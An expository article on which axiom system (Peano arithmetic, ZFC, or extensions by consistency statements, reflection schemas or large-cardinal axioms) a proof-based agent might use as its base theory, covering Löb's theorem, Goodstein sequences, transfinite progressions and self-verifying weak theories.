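# Choosing between Peano arithmetic, ZFC and stronger axiom systems as an agent's base theory

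## What a base theory is and how theories are compared

A proof-based agent is a simplified model of a decision-maker. It has a goal, a list of possible actions and a fixed set of axioms, called its base theory. The agent checks the proofs that these axioms allow one by one, and takes an action only when it finds a proof that the action serves the goal. If it finds none, it does nothing or takes a default action.

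The model leaves out uncertainty and, in most versions, limits on computing time, but it allows exact theorems about what an agent will and will not do. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff used it in 2013 to study self-modification. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* announced their paper on agents that approve the construction of agents much like themselves.

A badly chosen base theory can hurt such an agent in two ways. If the theory is too weak, it may contain no proof about an action that would serve the goal, so the agent passes up that action. If the theory has a false theorem, the agent may act on it. The usual candidates are Peano arithmetic, a theory of whole numbers, and ZFC, a much stronger theory of sets. Other candidates add axioms to one of these two.

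### Peano arithmetic and ZFC

First-order Peano arithmetic (PA) has a symbol for zero, symbols for addition and multiplication, and a mark for "the next number", so that x′ is the number after x. Its variables range over the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and over nothing else. The basic axioms fix how these symbols behave:

- x′ is never 0, and if x′ = y′ then x = y.
- Every number other than 0 is y′ for some y.
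- x + 0 = x, and x + y′ = (x + y)′.
- x × 0 = 0, and x × y′ = (x × y) + x.

These axioms alone make up a very weak theory, Robinson arithmetic or Q. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* explains, PA results from Q when one adds the induction schema. For every formula φ(x) of the language, the schema supplies the axiom

φ(0) ∧ ∀x(φ(x) → φ(x′)) → ∀x φ(x).

Peano arithmetic has an induction axiom for each formula. The axiom says that if 0 has the property the formula expresses, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. There are infinitely many formulas and so infinitely many axioms, but a program can check whether a given sentence is one of them. A proof-based agent needs this check to tell proofs from other strings of symbols.

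Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice (ZFC) has one basic symbol, ∈, for membership, and its variables range over sets. Sets with the same members are equal. Several axioms build new sets from old ones: pairs, unions, the set of all subsets of a set, the part of a set that satisfies a given formula, and the image of a set under a definable function. The axiom of infinity provides an infinite set. Foundation rules out endless descending chains of membership, and choice lets one pick a member from each set in any collection of non-empty sets. These axioms suffice for all ordinary mathematics.

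Numbers are not a basic notion in ZFC, so they are defined as sets. Zero is the empty set, and the number after n is n ∪ {n}, which makes 1 the set {0} and 2 the set {0, 1}. The axiom of infinity supplies a set that contains 0 and contains n ∪ {n} whenever it contains n. The smallest such set, ω, is the set of natural numbers. Induction is then a theorem, because the numbers in ω that satisfy a formula φ form a set, and if that set contains 0 and the number after each of its members, it is all of ω.

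Using ω, ZFC can define truth for sentences of arithmetic, working up from short formulas to long ones. It can then show that every axiom of PA is true and that the rules of logic lead from truths only to truths, so every theorem of PA is true of the natural numbers. Since a contradiction is not true, PA does not prove one. ZFC therefore proves that PA is consistent. The proof needs the axiom of infinity, since ZFC without it is exactly as strong as PA, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Second-order arithmetic, which adds variables for sets of numbers to PA, lies between PA and ZFC in strength. It covers ordinary analysis and algebra and is as strong as ZFC without the power-set axiom.

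### What a theory can express

What a theory can express, what it can prove, and whether its theorems are true are separate questions, though discussions of base theories often confuse them. What a theory can express depends only on its language. The variables of PA range over numbers, so an agent that reasons in PA has to code everything else as numbers, including programs, proofs and states of a world. This works well for finite objects. The general notion is interpretability. One theory is interpretable in another if the second can define the first's basic concepts so that the first's theorems translate into theorems of the second. If the second theory is consistent, then so is the first, but the translation does not preserve meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a simple theory of ancestors, which one can interpret in arithmetic even though ancestors are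 not numbers.

Statements about infinite objects are harder to express in arithmetic. In 1942 Reuben Goodstein submitted a paper with a theorem about certain sequences of numbers and, it seems, a claim that arithmetic could not prove it. *Goodstein's theorem revisited* (Rathjen, 2014) reconstructs what happened from letters. The referee, Paul Bernays, pointed out that the theorem concerned all sequences of a certain kind, and that first-order arithmetic has no variables for arbitrary sequences. The theorem was therefore not a sentence of PA, and Goodstein cut the claim. A restricted version of the theorem can be stated in PA, so it makes sense to ask whether PA proves that version.

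Among the sentences that PA can express, the useful classification goes by quantifiers. A quantifier is bounded if it ranges only over numbers below some limit, as in "there is a y less than x". Freund (2020), in *A mathematical commitment without computational strength*, gives the standard definitions:

- A Δ0 sentence has only bounded quantifiers, so a program can settle it by a finite search.
- A Σ1 sentence has the form ∃x φ(x), where φ is Δ0. "This program halts" is of this kind.
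- A Π1 sentence has the form ∀x φ(x), where φ is again Δ0. "This program never deletes the file" is of this kind.

Adding more alternating quantifiers gives further classes. A Π2 sentence has the form "for every x there is a y", as in "this program halts on every input", and a Σ2 sentence has the form "there is an x such that for every y". Even Q can prove every true Σ1 sentence, because some number passes the check and Q can carry out the check for that number. A true Π1 sentence covers infinitely many numbers, so no finite calculation can check them all.

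Proofs are finite strings, so PA can code them too. For any theory T whose axioms a program can recognise, there is an arithmetical formula for "y codes a proof in T of the sentence with code x". Adding "there is a y such that" in front gives a Σ1 formula for provability in T. Below, □A abbreviates the sentence "A is provable in T". The sentence Con(T) is ¬□⊥, where ⊥ is a fixed contradiction such as 0 ≠ 0. It is a Π1 sentence because it means that no number codes a proof of ⊥.

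### What a theory can prove

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that a consistent theory T does not prove Con(T), the sentence expressing T's consistency, if a program can recognise T's axioms and T contains a modest amount of arithmetic. So if PA and ZFC are consistent, PA does not prove Con(PA) and ZFC does not prove Con(ZFC). No weaker theory, such as PA, proves Con(ZFC) either, because ZFC proves everything the weaker theory proves.

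Theories can therefore be ordered by consistency strength, with S above T when S proves Con(T). ZFC is above PA by the argument already given. So is PA + Con(PA), formed by adding Con(PA) to PA as an axiom, and this step can be repeated indefinitely.

The textbook chapter *The Unprovability of Consistency* derives the second theorem from three facts about provability, which hold for PA and for every theory considered here:

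- P1: if T proves A, then T proves □A.
- P2: T proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
- P3: T proves □A → □□A.

P1 holds because T can verify any particular proof by calculation. P2 holds because joining a proof of A → B to a proof of A gives a proof of B. P3 is P1 formalized inside T, and checking it takes about a dozen pages of routine work.

The same three facts imply Löb's theorem, a more general result that Martin Löb proved in 1955. The theorem is that if T proves □A → A, then T proves A. So even a strong theory, if it is consistent, proves "if A is provable, then A" only for the sentences A that it also proves.

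For the derivation, suppose that T proves □A → A. A standard construction, the diagonal lemma, provides a sentence S that T proves equivalent to "if S is provable, then A". T then proves each of the following lines:

1. S ↔ (□S → A), by the choice of S.
2. □S → □(□S → A), from line 1 by P1 and P2.
3. □S → (□□S → □A), from line 2 by P2.
4. □S → □□S, by P3.
5. □S → □A, from lines 3 and 4.
6. □S → A, from line 5 and the assumption □A → A.
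7. S, from lines 1 and 6.
8. □S, from line 7 by P1.
9. A, from lines 6 and 8.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows from Löb's theorem. Con(T) is the sentence ¬□⊥, which is logically equivalent to □⊥ → ⊥. If T proves this sentence, then by Löb's theorem, with ⊥ in place of A, T also proves ⊥ and is inconsistent.

A proof-based agent therefore cannot, in general, infer A from "my axioms prove A" without having the proof of A itself. This is a problem when the agent must judge a successor with the same axioms, because it knows that the successor will act on proofs but has not seen those proofs.

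One can fill the gap by adding axioms to T. The reflection schema for T consists of the sentences "for every x, if T proves φ(x), then φ(x)", one for each formula φ, where "T proves φ(x)" means that T proves φ of the numeral for x. Con(T) corresponds to the case where φ is a contradiction. Adding Con(T) and adding the whole schema are both natural ways to add trust in T to T, but they differ greatly in what they allow an agent to prove.

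### Whether what a theory proves is true

A theory is sound if all its arithmetical theorems are true of the natural numbers. Soundness implies consistency, but a consistent theory can be unsound. The standard example is PA + ¬Con(PA), which is unsound because its added axiom, that PA is inconsistent, is false. The theory is still consistent, assuming PA is. If it were inconsistent, PA would refute ¬Con(PA) and so prove Con(PA), which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

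The theory proves the false statement that some number codes a proof of a contradiction in PA. For each particular number 0, 1, 2 and so on, it also proves that the number does not code such a proof. It proves the sentence that expresses its own inconsistency too, as an exercise in *The Unprovability of Consistency* asks the reader to show. No contradiction follows from these theorems.

Suppose an agent with this base theory can choose either 1,000 coins next week or 2,000 coins on the day a certain program halts. The program searches the proofs of PA for a contradiction, and the agent finds a proof that the program halts. By the agent's reasoning, either offer meets a goal of 1,000 coins, but only the second meets a goal of 2,000. With the higher goal, it takes the second offer and waits forever. Each morning it can verify that the program has not halted yet, but no observation ever refutes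 its theorem, because the theorem sets no limit on when the program halts.

Errors of this sort cannot occur with Π1 sentences if the theory is consistent and contains Q. Suppose a theory containing Q proves a false Π1 sentence ∀x φ(x). Then φ(n) is false for some number n, and Q proves ¬φ(n) by calculation, so the theory is inconsistent. An agent can therefore rely on a consistent theory of this kind for claims such as "this program never deletes the file". But a consistent theory can still prove "this program will halt" when the program runs forever. To rule that out, the agent needs a theory with no false Σ1 theorems, a property that logicians call 1-consistency.

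A theory with high consistency strength can still prove false statements. If ZFC is consistent, so is ZFC + ¬Con(ZFC). This theory proves Con(PA), so it is above PA in consistency strength, but it also proves the false Σ1 sentence ¬Con(ZFC). A designer who moves an agent to a stronger theory gains theorems but also faces the separate question of whether the new axioms are true.

### Goodstein sequences

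Consistency statements are rather artificial as examples of what a theory misses. Goodstein's sequences give a case with ordinary numbers. Start with any number and write it in base 2, as a sum of powers of 2, and write the exponents in base 2 as well, and any exponents inside them, until no number larger than 2 is left. Now replace every 2 by a 3 and subtract 1. Write the result in base 3 in the same thorough way, replace every 3 by a 4 and subtract 1, and continue. From the starting number 4 the first steps are these:

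| Base | Number in that base | Value | With ω for the base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2^2 | 4 | ω^ω |
| 3 | 2·3^2 + 2·3 + 2 | 26 | ω^2·2 + ω·2 + 2 |
| 4 | 2·4^2 + 2·4 + 1 | 41 | ω^2·2 + ω·2 + 1 |
| 5 | 2·5^2 + 2·5 | 60 | ω^2·2 + ω·2 |
| 6 | 2·6^2 + 6 + 5 | 83 | ω^2·2 + ω + 5 |

The first step, for instance, turns 2^2 into 3^3, which is 27, and subtracts 1. The values keep growing for an enormous number of steps, but they eventually fall, and the sequence reaches 0 when the base is 3·2^402653211 − 1, a number with more than 121 million digits.

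Goodstein proved that every such sequence reaches 0. His proof uses the ordinals in the last column of the table, which continue the counting numbers past the finite ones. After 0, 1, 2 and so on comes ω, then ω + 1, and much later ω·2, ω^2 and ω^ω. Changing the base from 3 to 4 doesn't change the ordinal, because ω replaces the base in both cases, but subtracting 1 makes it smaller. So the ordinals fall at every step, even while the numbers grow. Since a falling sequence of ordinals cannot go on forever, the sequence of numbers must reach 0.

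All ordinals that arise in this way are smaller than ε0, which is the limit of ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on, and the smallest ordinal α for which ω^α = α. PA can represent these ordinals because each has a finite notation that a number can code. For any fixed ordinal below ε0, PA can also prove that every descent from it ends. Each Goodstein sequence starts at a fixed ordinal below ε0, so for each starting number PA proves that the sequence ends. But each further level in the tower of exponents requires induction on a more complicated formula, and no single PA proof covers all levels.

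The general claim, "for every m, the sequence from m reaches 0", is a Π2 sentence, and Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that PA does not prove it. A shorter proof by Cichon, which Rathjen summarises, uses rates of growth. If PA can prove that a program halts on every input, the function the program computes cannot grow faster than a certain bound. The Goodstein function, which takes m to the number of steps until the sequence from m reaches 0, grows faster than that bound.

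The proof-theoretic ordinal of a theory is the supremum of the orderings that the theory proves to be well-founded (free of endless descents), counting only orderings that a simple kind of program, called primitive recursive, can compute. For PA it is ε0 (*Reflection ranks via infinitary derivations*, 2021). This value goes back to Gerhard Gentzen's 1936 consistency proof, which assigns an ordinal below ε0 to each derivation in PA and gives a procedure that turns any derivation of a contradiction into another such derivation with a smaller ordinal. A single contradiction would therefore start an endless descent. If PA could prove that there are no such descents, it could prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

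Paris and Harrington are usually credited with finding, in 1977, the first natural statement that PA cannot prove. Kripke (2021), in *Mathematical Incompleteness Results in First-Order Peano Arithmetic*, argues that Gentzen deserves the credit, and regards Goodstein's theorem as Gentzen's result in number-theoretic form.

### Two ways to be one step stronger

PA + Con(PA) and PA with its reflection schema both prove the consistency of PA. Only the second proves that all Goodstein sequences end.

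The reflection schema gives a short proof that every sequence reaches 0. Let φ(m) be the formula "the sequence from m reaches 0". A uniform recipe uses ordinals to produce a proof of φ(m) in PA for each m. The recipe manipulates finite strings, and PA can verify that it works for every m. So PA proves the sentence "for every m, PA proves φ(m)", and the instance of the schema for φ then gives "for every m, φ(m)". The use of ordinals matters because, although one could also prove each φ(m) by computing the whole sequence, showing that all of these proofs exist would require already knowing that all the computations end. Freund reports that Georg Kreisel and Azriel Lévy had determined the exact strength of the schema, which is that adding it to PA amounts to adding induction along the ordinals up to ε0.

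Con(PA) fails because it is a true Π1 sentence. Freund recalls that adding such a sentence to a theory never makes more functions provably total. A computable function is provably total in a theory if the theory proves, for some program that computes it, that the program halts on every input. Suppose ψ is a true Π1 sentence and PA + ψ proves that a program halts on every input. We can change the program so that it also searches for a counterexample to ψ, and stops with any output if it finds one. PA alone proves that the changed program always halts, because either ψ holds and the original part halts, or ψ fails and the search succeeds. Since ψ is in fact true, the search never succeeds, and the changed program computes the same function as the original. The Goodstein function is not provably total in PA, so adding Con(PA) or any other true Π1 sentence does not make it provably total.

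A weaker form of reflection, the local schema, fails for the same reason. It has the axiom "if PA proves φ, then φ" only for complete sentences φ, without the variable x. If PA proves φ, the axiom is redundant. If PA does not prove φ, then "PA does not prove φ" is a true Π1 sentence, and the axiom follows from it. So the local schema adds nothing beyond what follows from PA and the true Π1 sentences, which do not prove the Goodstein theorem. The variable lets reflection combine infinitely many separate proofs into one general statement.

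These two kinds of extension correspond to two scales on which logicians measure theories. *On the inevitability of the consistency operator* (2017) notes that the Π1 theorems of a natural theory often match those obtained by repeatedly adding consistency statements to a weak starting theory, while its Π2 theorems match those obtained by adding 1-consistency statements in the same way. The second scale also determines which functions are provably total, and *Reflection algebras and conservation results for theories of iterated truth* (2019) describes how to read them off from repeated reflection for Π2 sentences. The Goodstein argument needs only the part of the schema that concerns Σ1 formulas, which expresses the 1-consistency of PA. The proof-theoretic ordinal stays at ε0 when one adds Con(PA), but rises to ε1, the next solution of ω^α = α, when one adds the schema in a language with a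 letter for an arbitrary set of numbers.

Con(PA) is still useful to an agent when it matters which program the agent uses. For example, one program takes an input x, searches the first x proofs of PA, runs forever if it finds a contradiction, and otherwise outputs 0. It always outputs 0. PA cannot prove that it halts on every input, because that would amount to proving Con(PA), but PA + Con(PA) can. The extra axiom therefore helps an agent that has to vouch for this particular program, while PA is enough for an agent that only needs some program that always outputs 0.

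## 1936 to the present: extending a theory that cannot prove its own consistency

Gentzen's 1936 consistency proof for PA relies on an assumption that PA cannot prove. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, every consistency proof for a theory needs some assumption from outside it. Logicians have two systematic ways to add such assumptions. They can repeatedly add consistency statements or reflection schemas, or they can extend ZFC with axioms about very large infinite sets. Each of these axioms settles many consistency questions at once.

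### Repeating the consistency statement

Write PA+1 for PA + Con(PA), PA+2 for PA+1 with Con(PA+1) added, and so on. The union of all these theories, PA+ω, still does not prove its own consistency, so one can add Con(PA+ω) and continue. Turing (1939), in *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals*, carried the process through all the ordinals that a program can represent. For a starting theory T the rules are:

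- T_0 is T.
- T_(α+1) is T_α + Con(T_α).
- If λ is a limit ordinal, one like ω with no ordinal immediately before it, then T_λ is the union of all T_α with α below λ.

At a limit ordinal λ, the sentence Con(T_λ) depends on how the axioms of T_λ are described. The usual description uses Stephen Kleene's system of ordinal notations, in which a notation for a limit ordinal contains a program that outputs notations for larger and larger ordinals below it. Many programs output 0, 1, 2 and so on, so ω has many notations. These notations all give the same axioms at stage ω, but they can give different consistency statements, and so different theories at stage ω + 1.

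Turing proved that for every true Π1 sentence there is a notation for ω + 1 whose theory proves the sentence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing's and Feferman's Results on Recursive Progressions* gives a short proof. Let the sentence be ∀x ψ(x), where a program can check ψ for each number. Now write a program e that does the following on input n:

1. It checks ψ(0), ψ(1) and so on up to ψ(n).
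2. If all of them hold, it outputs the notation for n.
3. If one of them fails, it outputs the notation for the stage just after the limit of e itself.

The recursion theorem, a standard result, lets a program use its own code in this way. Since ∀x ψ(x) is true, the third case never occurs, and e gives a notation for ω. Let U be the theory at this stage. The next theory, U + Con(U), proves ∀x ψ(x) as follows. Suppose ψ(m) failed for some m. From input m onwards, e would output the stage after its own limit, so U would contain the axiom Con(U). By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, U would then be inconsistent. This contradicts Con(U), which the new theory has as an axiom, so ψ(m) holds for every m.

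The axioms Con(PA), Con(PA+1) and so on play no part in this argument. Franzén (2003), in *Progressions of theories*, pointed out that the sequence runs to ω + 1 only because an unusual description of the axioms can first enter at a limit stage, and that a one-step version is just as informative. For example, Goldbach's conjecture is the Π1 sentence that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A list of axioms can be described as "the axioms of PA, and also 0 = 1 if Goldbach's conjecture has a counterexample". If the conjecture is true, the list contains exactly the axioms of PA. PA can prove that if the list under this description is consistent, then the conjecture holds, because a counterexample would put 0 = 1 on the list. Adding this consistency statement to PA therefore lets it prove the conjecture. But nobody can tell that the list is just PA without already knowing that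 the conjecture is true.

If the original sentence is false, Turing's recipe still produces a theory that proves it, but that theory is inconsistent and so proves every sentence. An agent that used the recipe would have to check whether e really gives a notation for ω, which amounts to checking whether the original sentence is true.

### Repeating the reflection schema

Repeatedly adding the local reflection schema, the form without the variable x, yields only theorems that follow from PA and true Π1 sentences. If all the axioms at one stage follow from PA and true Π1 sentences, so do the axioms at the next, by the previous section's argument for a single step. No such progression therefore proves Goodstein's theorem. According to *Feferman's completeness theorem* (Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger, 2024), Turing had conjectured that local reflection would reach every arithmetical truth, and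 Solomon Feferman refuted this in 1962.

Feferman also showed that iterating the full schema, with the variable, does reach every arithmetical truth. The first step adds PA's reflection schema to PA, the second adds the reflection schema of the resulting theory, and so on through the ordinals. For every true arithmetical sentence, there is a notation for an ordinal below ω^(ω^(ω+1)) at which the theory proves it.

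Feferman's proof is very intricate, but Pakhomov and colleagues found a simpler one with three steps. Their proof uses ACA0, which adds to PA the sets of numbers that arithmetical formulas define but proves no new arithmetical sentences.

1. For any arithmetical sentence φ there is a computable ordering L such that ACA0 proves "φ holds if and only if L has no endless descent".
2. Adding "L has no endless descent" to ACA0 gives the same arithmetical theorems as adding induction along L to PA.
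3. If one repeats reflection along L and then once more, the resulting theory proves induction along L.

The final theory therefore proves φ. Here too, the construction works whether or not φ is true. If φ is false, L has an endless descent and the theory built along it proves a falsehood. To choose between an ordering for φ and another for ¬φ, an agent would have to know which one has no endless descent, and this is the same as knowing whether φ is true.

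The ordinals involved can be quite small. Pakhomov and colleagues show that an ordering of length ω + 1 is enough for any true Π3 sentence, one that begins "for every x there is a y such that for every z". More generally, length ω^n + 1 is enough for any true Π sentence with 2n + 1 alternating quantifiers, but some true Π sentences with 2n alternating quantifiers need a length greater than ω^n. So if one may choose any notation, the number of steps does not measure how hard a sentence is to prove.

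No single notation gives a theory that proves every arithmetical truth, because no consistent theory of arithmetic whose axioms a program can list proves even every true Π1 sentence. Feferman found infinite paths through the notations along which reflection proves every arithmetical truth. But according to *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021), no such path can be defined, even by a formula that begins "there is a set of numbers such that" and continues in arithmetical terms. Franzén adds that an agent able to recognise ordinal notations in general could decide every arithmetical sentence without using reflection.

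Gentzen's method allows the same trick. *Reflection Principles and Ordinal Analysis* (Walsh, 2020) describes a theorem of Kreisel, Shoenfield and Wang that any consistent theory of the usual kind has an ordering along which induction proves the theory's consistency over very weak arithmetic. The proof again encodes the truth of the consistency statement in the ordering.

Progressions are more informative when people understand the ordering independently. Franzén's *Transfinite Progressions* (2004) contrasts Turing's and Feferman's approach with the work of Ulf Schmerl and Lev Beklemishev, who begin with a well-behaved ordering and get exact comparisons between repeated reflection principles. A designer who accepts PA as true has good reason to accept PA+1, PA+2 and, with the ordinary listing of their axioms, PA+ω. The same reasoning applies to any later stage whose notation the designer knows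 to be genuine.

### Large-cardinal axioms

Large-cardinal axioms achieve much more in a single step. In ZFC every set appears at some stage of a hierarchy. V_0 is the empty set, V_(α+1) is the set of all subsets of V_α, and at a limit ordinal λ, V_λ is the union of the earlier stages. Cardinals are the ordinals that measure the sizes of sets, and the smallest infinite one is ω. A cardinal κ is inaccessible if it meets these conditions:

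- κ is larger than ω.
- If a set has fewer than κ members, it also has fewer than κ subsets.
- A union of fewer than κ sets, each with fewer than κ members, has fewer than κ members.

The number ω meets the last two conditions, since taking subsets or finite unions of finite sets never produces an infinite set. Similarly, an inaccessible cardinal cannot be reached from anything below it.

If κ is inaccessible, V_κ satisfies every axiom of ZFC. V_κ contains ω because κ is larger than ω. If V_κ contains a set x, every subset of x appears no later than x does, so the power set of x appears one stage later, still before κ. The hardest axiom to check is replacement, by which the image of a set under a definable function is a set. By the last two conditions, every set in V_κ has fewer than κ members, so its image does too. Each member of the image appears at a stage before κ, and by the last condition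 these stages have a common bound below κ, so the image is in V_κ.

ZFC plus "there is an inaccessible cardinal" proves that ZFC has a model, a structure in which all its axioms hold. An inconsistent theory has no model, so the extended theory also proves Con(ZFC). Therefore ZFC, if consistent, cannot prove that an inaccessible cardinal exists.

The new axiom implies much more than Con(ZFC). V_κ contains the real natural numbers, so an arithmetical sentence holds in V_κ exactly when it is true. If ZFC proves an arithmetical sentence, the sentence holds in V_κ and is therefore true. So this one axiom implies the whole reflection schema for the arithmetical theorems of ZFC. Con(ZFC) is also true, so it holds in V_κ, which makes V_κ a model of ZFC + Con(ZFC). That theory is therefore consistent too, and one can repeat the argument.

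A Mahlo cardinal is an inaccessible cardinal κ such that every closed unbounded set of ordinals below κ contains an inaccessible cardinal. A set of ordinals below κ is unbounded if it has members above every ordinal below κ, and closed if it contains every limit of its members that is below κ. For any α below κ, the ordinals between α and κ form a closed unbounded set, so one of them is an inaccessible cardinal. V_κ is then a model of ZFC with inaccessible cardinals above every ordinal, as Hamkins (2022) notes in *Nonlinearity and illfoundedness in the hierarchy of large cardinal consistency strength*.

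The table also includes two much larger kinds of cardinal. A measurable cardinal is the first ordinal that moves under some map from the universe of sets into a part of it, where the map preserves the truth of every formula. Woodin cardinals satisfy a more complicated condition on such maps.

| Axiom added to ZFC | Why the theory proves the row above consistent |
|---|---|
| None | |
| Con(ZFC) | The added axiom is the statement itself. |
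| An inaccessible cardinal κ | V_κ is a model of ZFC + Con(ZFC). |
| Inaccessible cardinals above every ordinal | If κ is the second of them, V_κ contains the first. |
| A Mahlo cardinal κ | V_κ has inaccessible cardinals above every ordinal. |
| A measurable cardinal κ | There are Mahlo cardinals below κ, so V_κ contains one. |
| A Woodin cardinal δ | There are measurable cardinals below δ, so V_δ contains one. |

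A theory lower in the table does not always imply the ones above it. For example, the existence of a Mahlo cardinal implies that the theory with inaccessible cardinals above every ordinal is consistent. It does not imply the theory itself, because there may be no inaccessible cardinals above the Mahlo cardinal.

### Choice and the continuum hypothesis

Other well-known axioms of set theory prove nothing new about the natural numbers. One is the axiom of choice, which turns ZF into ZFC. Another is the continuum hypothesis, according to which every infinite set of real numbers is the same size as either the set of natural numbers or the set of all real numbers.

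Gödel showed that the axiom of choice and the continuum hypothesis are consistent with ZF by defining a smaller universe of sets, the constructible universe L. Like the full universe V, L is built in stages, but each stage adds only those subsets of the previous stage that a formula can define using members of that previous stage as parameters. ZF proves that L satisfies the axioms of ZF as well as choice and the continuum hypothesis. L has the same natural numbers as V, with the same addition and multiplication, so an arithmetical sentence is true in L exactly when it is true in V.

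Suppose ZFC plus the continuum hypothesis proves an arithmetical sentence φ. ZF proves that every axiom used in the proof holds in L. So φ holds in L, and since φ is arithmetical, it is true. This argument is itself a proof of φ in ZF. Joseph Shoenfield's absoluteness theorem of 1961 extends the result to sentences of the form "for every set X of natural numbers there is a set Y of natural numbers such that", followed by an arithmetical condition on X and Y.

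Denying the continuum hypothesis adds no arithmetical theorems to ZFC either. In 1963 Paul Cohen introduced forcing, a method that extends a model of ZFC to a larger one in which the hypothesis is false, without adding any natural numbers. So ZF, ZFC, and ZFC with the continuum hypothesis or its negation all have the same arithmetical theorems. An agent that judges its actions only by arithmetical sentences about programs can prove the same ones in any of these theories.

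### Whether strong theories form a single line

A designer who wants a theory stronger than ZFC has many extensions to choose from, and some of them contradict each other. But many set theorists hold that any two natural theories can be compared by consistency strength, and that there is no infinite sequence of natural theories in which each is strictly weaker than the one before. In the ordering they use, which is slightly broader than the one so far, S is no stronger than T if a fixed base theory, such as PA or ZFC, proves that Con(T) implies Con(S). Walsh calls this pattern among natural theories an empirical phenomenon and gives examples that range from fragments of arithmetic to strong extensions of set theory.

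*The Consistency Hierarchy Thesis* (Meadows, 2025) examines John Steel's version of the claim, which conjectures that every natural extension of ZFC has the same consistency strength as ZFC with some large-cardinal axiom. For instance, an axiom that one player has a winning strategy in every infinite game of a certain class has the strength of one Woodin cardinal. Large-cardinal axioms are usually easy to compare with each other, by short arguments like those in the table.

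The evidence has gaps. Most experts expect the proper forcing axiom, a principle that grew out of Cohen's method, to have the strength of a supercompact cardinal, a still larger kind of cardinal, but nobody has proved it. Quine's set theory NF had no accepted consistency proof for decades, until Holmes and Wilshaw produced one that a computer has verified. Still, Meadows reports no counterexample that set theorists accept.

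The claim matters for base theories because the usual methods of comparison, forcing and inner models such as L, leave arithmetical truths unchanged. Steel, whom Walsh quotes, concludes that of any two natural theories, the stronger proves all the arithmetical theorems of the weaker. If he is right, a designer with arithmetical goals only has to decide how strong a theory to use.

Some theories cannot be compared by consistency strength. Hamkins uses a sentence η that means "for every proof of η from PA + Con(PA), there is a proof of ¬η with a smaller code". PA + Con(PA) proves neither η nor ¬η, so it has a model in which η is false. In this model there is a proof of η with no smaller proof of ¬η. PA can verify this by a finite check, and it implies ¬η, so in this model PA proves ¬η. PA + η is therefore inconsistent there, while PA + ¬η is consistent because Con(PA) holds. A similar argument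 gives a model with the roles reversed, so neither Con(PA + η) nor Con(PA + ¬η) implies the other.

Set theorists usually dismiss such examples as artificial, so Hamkins looked for more ordinary ones. His first type of example has the form "there are n inaccessible cardinals", where n is the output of a given program. Mathematicians often describe numbers by computations, as when they write 2^100.

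Let T be ZFC with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals. Hamkins's program searches for a proof in T that the program's own outputs differ from some finite table. If it finds one, it outputs the values in that table. If T is consistent, the search never succeeds, because success would let T also prove, by calculation, that the outputs match the table. So T cannot rule out any table. For any two inputs, T has models in which the first gives a smaller output than the second and models in which it gives a larger one, and Hamkins uses these to show that the corresponding theories have incomparable strengths. Because the program never halts in reality, he also offers a version that makes sense whether or not it halts, "there are at least as many measurable cardinals as this program has running steps".

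His second type is a cautious list of the axioms of ZFC, which stops if the axioms listed so far prove that ZFC is inconsistent. If ZFC does not prove its own inconsistency, the list contains all of ZFC. But the consistency statement for this list is strictly weaker than Con(ZFC). In models where the list stops early, it contains only finitely many axioms, and ZFC proves every finite part of itself consistent. Even more cautious lists give an endless sequence of weaker and weaker consistency statements.

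Meadows replies that the program halts only in models with extra "numbers" beyond 0, 1, 2 and so on, and that the number of steps it takes is one of these extras. With the real natural numbers, all the sentences in the running-steps version mean that there are infinitely many measurable cardinals, so the comparison in the other models is not between the theories a mathematician would have in mind. Steel objects to the cautious list, arguing that if mathematicians found a proof in ZFC that ZFC is inconsistent, they would look for what was wrong with the ideas behind ZFC rather than simply keep the axioms listed up to that point. Meadows admits that these replies do not settle the matter, because "natural" has no precise definition. Hamkins concludes that logicians should stop appealing to naturalness and state exactly which properties they want a theory to have.

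How a theory is described matters to a proof-based agent, even if set theorists are right about natural theories. A program generates the agent's axioms, and Con(T) is a statement about that program. Turing's trick and the cautious list both generate a familiar set of axioms with an unusual program, which changes what Con(T) implies. A designer who lists the axioms of PA or ZFC in the ordinary way avoids this problem, but an agent that writes axiom lists for its successors might not.

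### Weak theories that prove their own consistency

The opposite approach is to weaken a theory until it can prove a form of its own consistency. Kleene showed how to add to almost any theory an axiom stating "there is no proof of 0 = 1 from the other axioms together with this one". Adding this axiom to PA makes it inconsistent, because Gödel's second incompleteness theorem still applies to the extended theory. Willard (2001), in *Self-Verifying Axiom Systems, the Incompleteness Theorem and Related Reflection Principles*, constructed theories weak enough to stay consistent with such an axiom.

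Willard's theories drop the assumption that operations on numbers can always produce larger ones. PA proves that any two numbers x and y have a product. His theories have a formula for "x times y is z", but no axiom that such a z always exists. Their basic functions include subtraction and division, whose results are never larger than the largest input. *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results* (Willard 2011) shows how the form of self-trust available to a theory depends on which growth axioms it keeps.

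The form of proof matters too. Ordinary proofs allow one to infer B from A and A → B. Semantic tableaux, a method that breaks formulas into parts to look for a counterexample, do not use this rule.

| Operations that always have a result | What the theory can prove about itself |
|---|---|
| None, not even adding 1 | Some theories prove that no ordinary proof leads to a contradiction. |
| Adding 1 | Natural theories of this kind cannot prove that. |
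| Adding 1 and addition | Some theories prove that no tableau proof leads to a contradiction. |
| Adding 1, addition and multiplication | Natural theories of this kind cannot prove even that. |

Many of these theories still prove all the Π1 theorems of PA, restated in terms of relations. They can prove, for instance, that if x times y is z, then y times x is z. But they must violate at least one of the facts P1 to P3 from the derivation of Löb's theorem, since no consistent theory that satisfies all three can prove its own consistency. The usual justification of P2 joins two proofs, which does not work with tableaux.

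Willard's theories only partly avoid Löb's theorem. Willard shows that if such a theory is consistent and proves PA's Π1 theorems about subtraction and division, it cannot prove "if A is provable, then A" for every Π1 sentence A. Some of his theories do prove a limited form: if a Π1 sentence is provable, then it holds for all numbers up to x, provided x is not unusually large. In one version, this proviso means that a number at least as large as x + 2 exists.

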